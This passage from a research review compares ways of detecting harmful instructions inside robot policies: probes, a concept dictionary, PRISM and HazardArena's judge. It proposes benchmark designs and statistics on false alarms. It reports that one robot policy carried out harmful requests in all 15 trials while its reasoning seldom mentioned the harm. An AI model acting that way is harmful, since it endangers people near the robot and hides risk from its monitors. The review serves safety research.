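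It's less clear that the method works by recognising harm. When the researchers gave every concept, including harmless ones such as "bowl", the same danger rating, the robot completed 8.4% of the harmful tasks, almost the same as with the original ratings. When they shuffled the ratings among the hazardous concepts, it completed 13.1%. Weakening whichever concepts are most active may be enough to stop a robot from finding or moving the object. For ordinary tasks, the paper reports the effect of equal ratings only on a vision-language model, whose success rate fell from 59.2% to 52.1%.

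The test also counts a harmful task as prevented when the robot doesn't complete it, so the 7.8% doesn't show whether the arm stayed away from the stove or dropped the can on the way there. Recording commits, as HazardArena does, would distinguish these two cases.

Wen and colleagues also report large improvements on benchmarks in which an attacker disguises a harmful request. They tested vision-language models rather than VLA models, so the results provide little evidence about what remains after robot training.

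### Why the two results differ

Karne and Balaji's results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues because the two teams looked for different information. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the instruction names a dangerous object or substance. Karne and Balaji had the robot turn on the same stove in the harmful and harmless versions, which differ in why someone wants it on.

Robot training probably preserves information about which object an instruction names better than information about why the request was made. A policy has to represent the named object to pick up the right one. The reason for the request doesn't affect any movement in the demonstrations, so nothing in training favors preserving it. This would explain why a program can find "gasoline" in π0.5's last layer while a probe has trouble finding an implied wish to hurt a cat, and the two results could both be correct.

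They also measured success differently. Karne and Balaji checked whether a probe could identify harmful instructions. Wen and colleagues mainly checked whether the robot still completed harmful tasks after the edit, but an edit can stop a task without identifying what made it harmful.

If this explanation is right, the dictionary should have two weaknesses. It would miss harm that depends on the reason for an action, because words such as "stove" and "bowl" appear in both the harmful and harmless versions of an instruction. It might also interfere with safe uses of dangerous things, such as moving a gasoline can away from a heater. Wen and colleagues' harmless comparison tasks only partly test the second weakness, because the dangerous object was absent from some of them. Running the dictionary on Karne and Balaji's instructions would directly test the first.

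### Danger that depends on a combination

Some instructions are dangerous even though they contain neither a dangerous object nor a harmful reason, such as an instruction to put a metal fork in a microwave. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, trained a linear probe called PRISM to recognise them. It reads one layer of an ordinary language model that has had no robot training, and it uses no images.

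On 600 household instructions from an existing benchmark, PRISM was right on 86–88%, depending on the language model. A classifier based on word frequencies was right on 80%, so vocabulary alone is enough to solve much of the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues therefore built a test in which single words don't help identify unsafe instructions. They combined household objects with places to put them, and made sure every object and every place appeared in both safe and unsafe instructions. Here is a small invented version.

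| | Into the microwave | Onto a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Metal fork | Unsafe | Safe |
| Glass of water | Safe | Unsafe |

Each object and each place appears once with each label, so a classifier has to use the combination. On 10,000 instructions built from 650 combinations, the word-frequency classifier had an AUROC of 0.497, no better than guessing.

PRISM scored 0.905, but the training and test instructions included the same combinations in different wording, so a probe could memorise which combinations are unsafe, such as a fork in a microwave. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to physics, and it still scored 0.735. When they tested only on combinations left out of training, PRISM scored 0.718 and the probe trained on unrelated labels scored 0.398.

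The second figure is below 0.5 because of how the test is balanced. If the fork in the microwave is left out of the small table above, the remaining fork example and the remaining microwave example are both safe. A classifier that adds up what it has learned about each word will therefore wrongly guess "safe" for the fork in the microwave. PRISM's 0.718 should thus be compared with 0.398 rather than 0.5. The 0.718 may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the layer using a test that shared combinations between training and testing.

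This is good evidence that a language model's activations contain some information about physical danger beyond the individual words. PRISM is still a weak detector, though. On 2,000 of these instructions, it missed 31% of the unsafe ones and flagged 35% of the safe ones. Language models that answered "safe" or "unsafe" directly missed 3–13% of the unsafe instructions but flagged 71–89% of the safe ones.

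PRISM's results also come from models that had never controlled a robot, so they don't show whether the same information would remain after the training that turns such a model into a VLA policy.

### A test for a value detector

A detector of value violations should distinguish permissible from impermissible acts when the movement is the same. It should do so without relying on particular words, detect kinds of violation it wasn't trained on, and work on the activations of the policy that controls the robot. Each of the four projects addresses only some of these requirements.

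| Project | Same movement | Words alone don't help | New kinds of violation | Reads a robot-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karne and Balaji | Yes | No | New tasks only | Yes |
| Concept dictionary | Yes | No | Only in a vision-language model | Yes |
| PRISM | No robot | Yes | New combinations only | No |
| HazardArena's judge | Yes | No | Results for seven categories | No |

PRISM's way of balancing words could be combined with a physical task. Suppose a white and a blue bottle of tablets stand on a counter, and the robot receives one of these instructions:

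- "The white tablets are for tonight and the blue ones have expired. Throw away the white ones."
- "The blue tablets are for tonight and the white ones have expired. Throw away the white ones."

Both instructions contain the same words and require the same movement, but only the first is harmful. Two more instructions ask for the blue bottle, so that neither colour is a sign of harm. A bag-of-words classifier can't do better than chance on this set, but a good text guard might, so the probe should also be compared with one. In another version, the instruction stays the same and a detail in the picture, such as the expiry date on the bottle, determines whether the action is harmful. A guard that reads only the instruction can't distinguish the harmful case from the safe one.

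To test whether the probe detects new kinds of violation, researchers could train it on six of HazardArena's seven categories and test it on the seventh, repeating this for each category. They should report each category separately, because an average would hide a complete failure in one category, like the external judge's on property. In PRISM, probes trained only on instructions with openly harmful wording caught 20–33% of the instructions whose danger came from physical effects, which suggests that this test will be hard.

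The activations should come from the final policy while it is controlling the robot. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a policy that wrote out its reasoning controlled a low-cost arm in 15 trials with harmful requests and never refused. A separate safety check identified the harm in every trial, but the policy's own reasoning mentioned it in only 3 of 464 calls and was mostly about grasping and moving. A probe that detects harm when a model is answering a question about safety may therefore detect much less when the model is deciding where to put the gripper. Running the same probe on the backbone before robot training would show whether training removed the information or the backbone never had it. A small nonlinear probe could check whether a linear one had missed it.

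Researchers should compare harmful and harmless requests only among completed attempts, so that a detector can't score well by detecting botched execution instead of harm. They should count an alarm as timely only if it comes before the commit point. They should also include policies trained to refuse, to check that the alarm doesn't go off when a policy correctly backs out of a task.

The test also needs many harmless requests. If harmful requests are as rare as failures of a reliable robot, most alarms will be wrong unless the false-alarm rate is very low. Confirming a rate of 1% or less takes about 300 harmless requests with no false alarms. Karne and Balaji had 51 harmless controls, and they calculated that a monitor that flags none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 7%.
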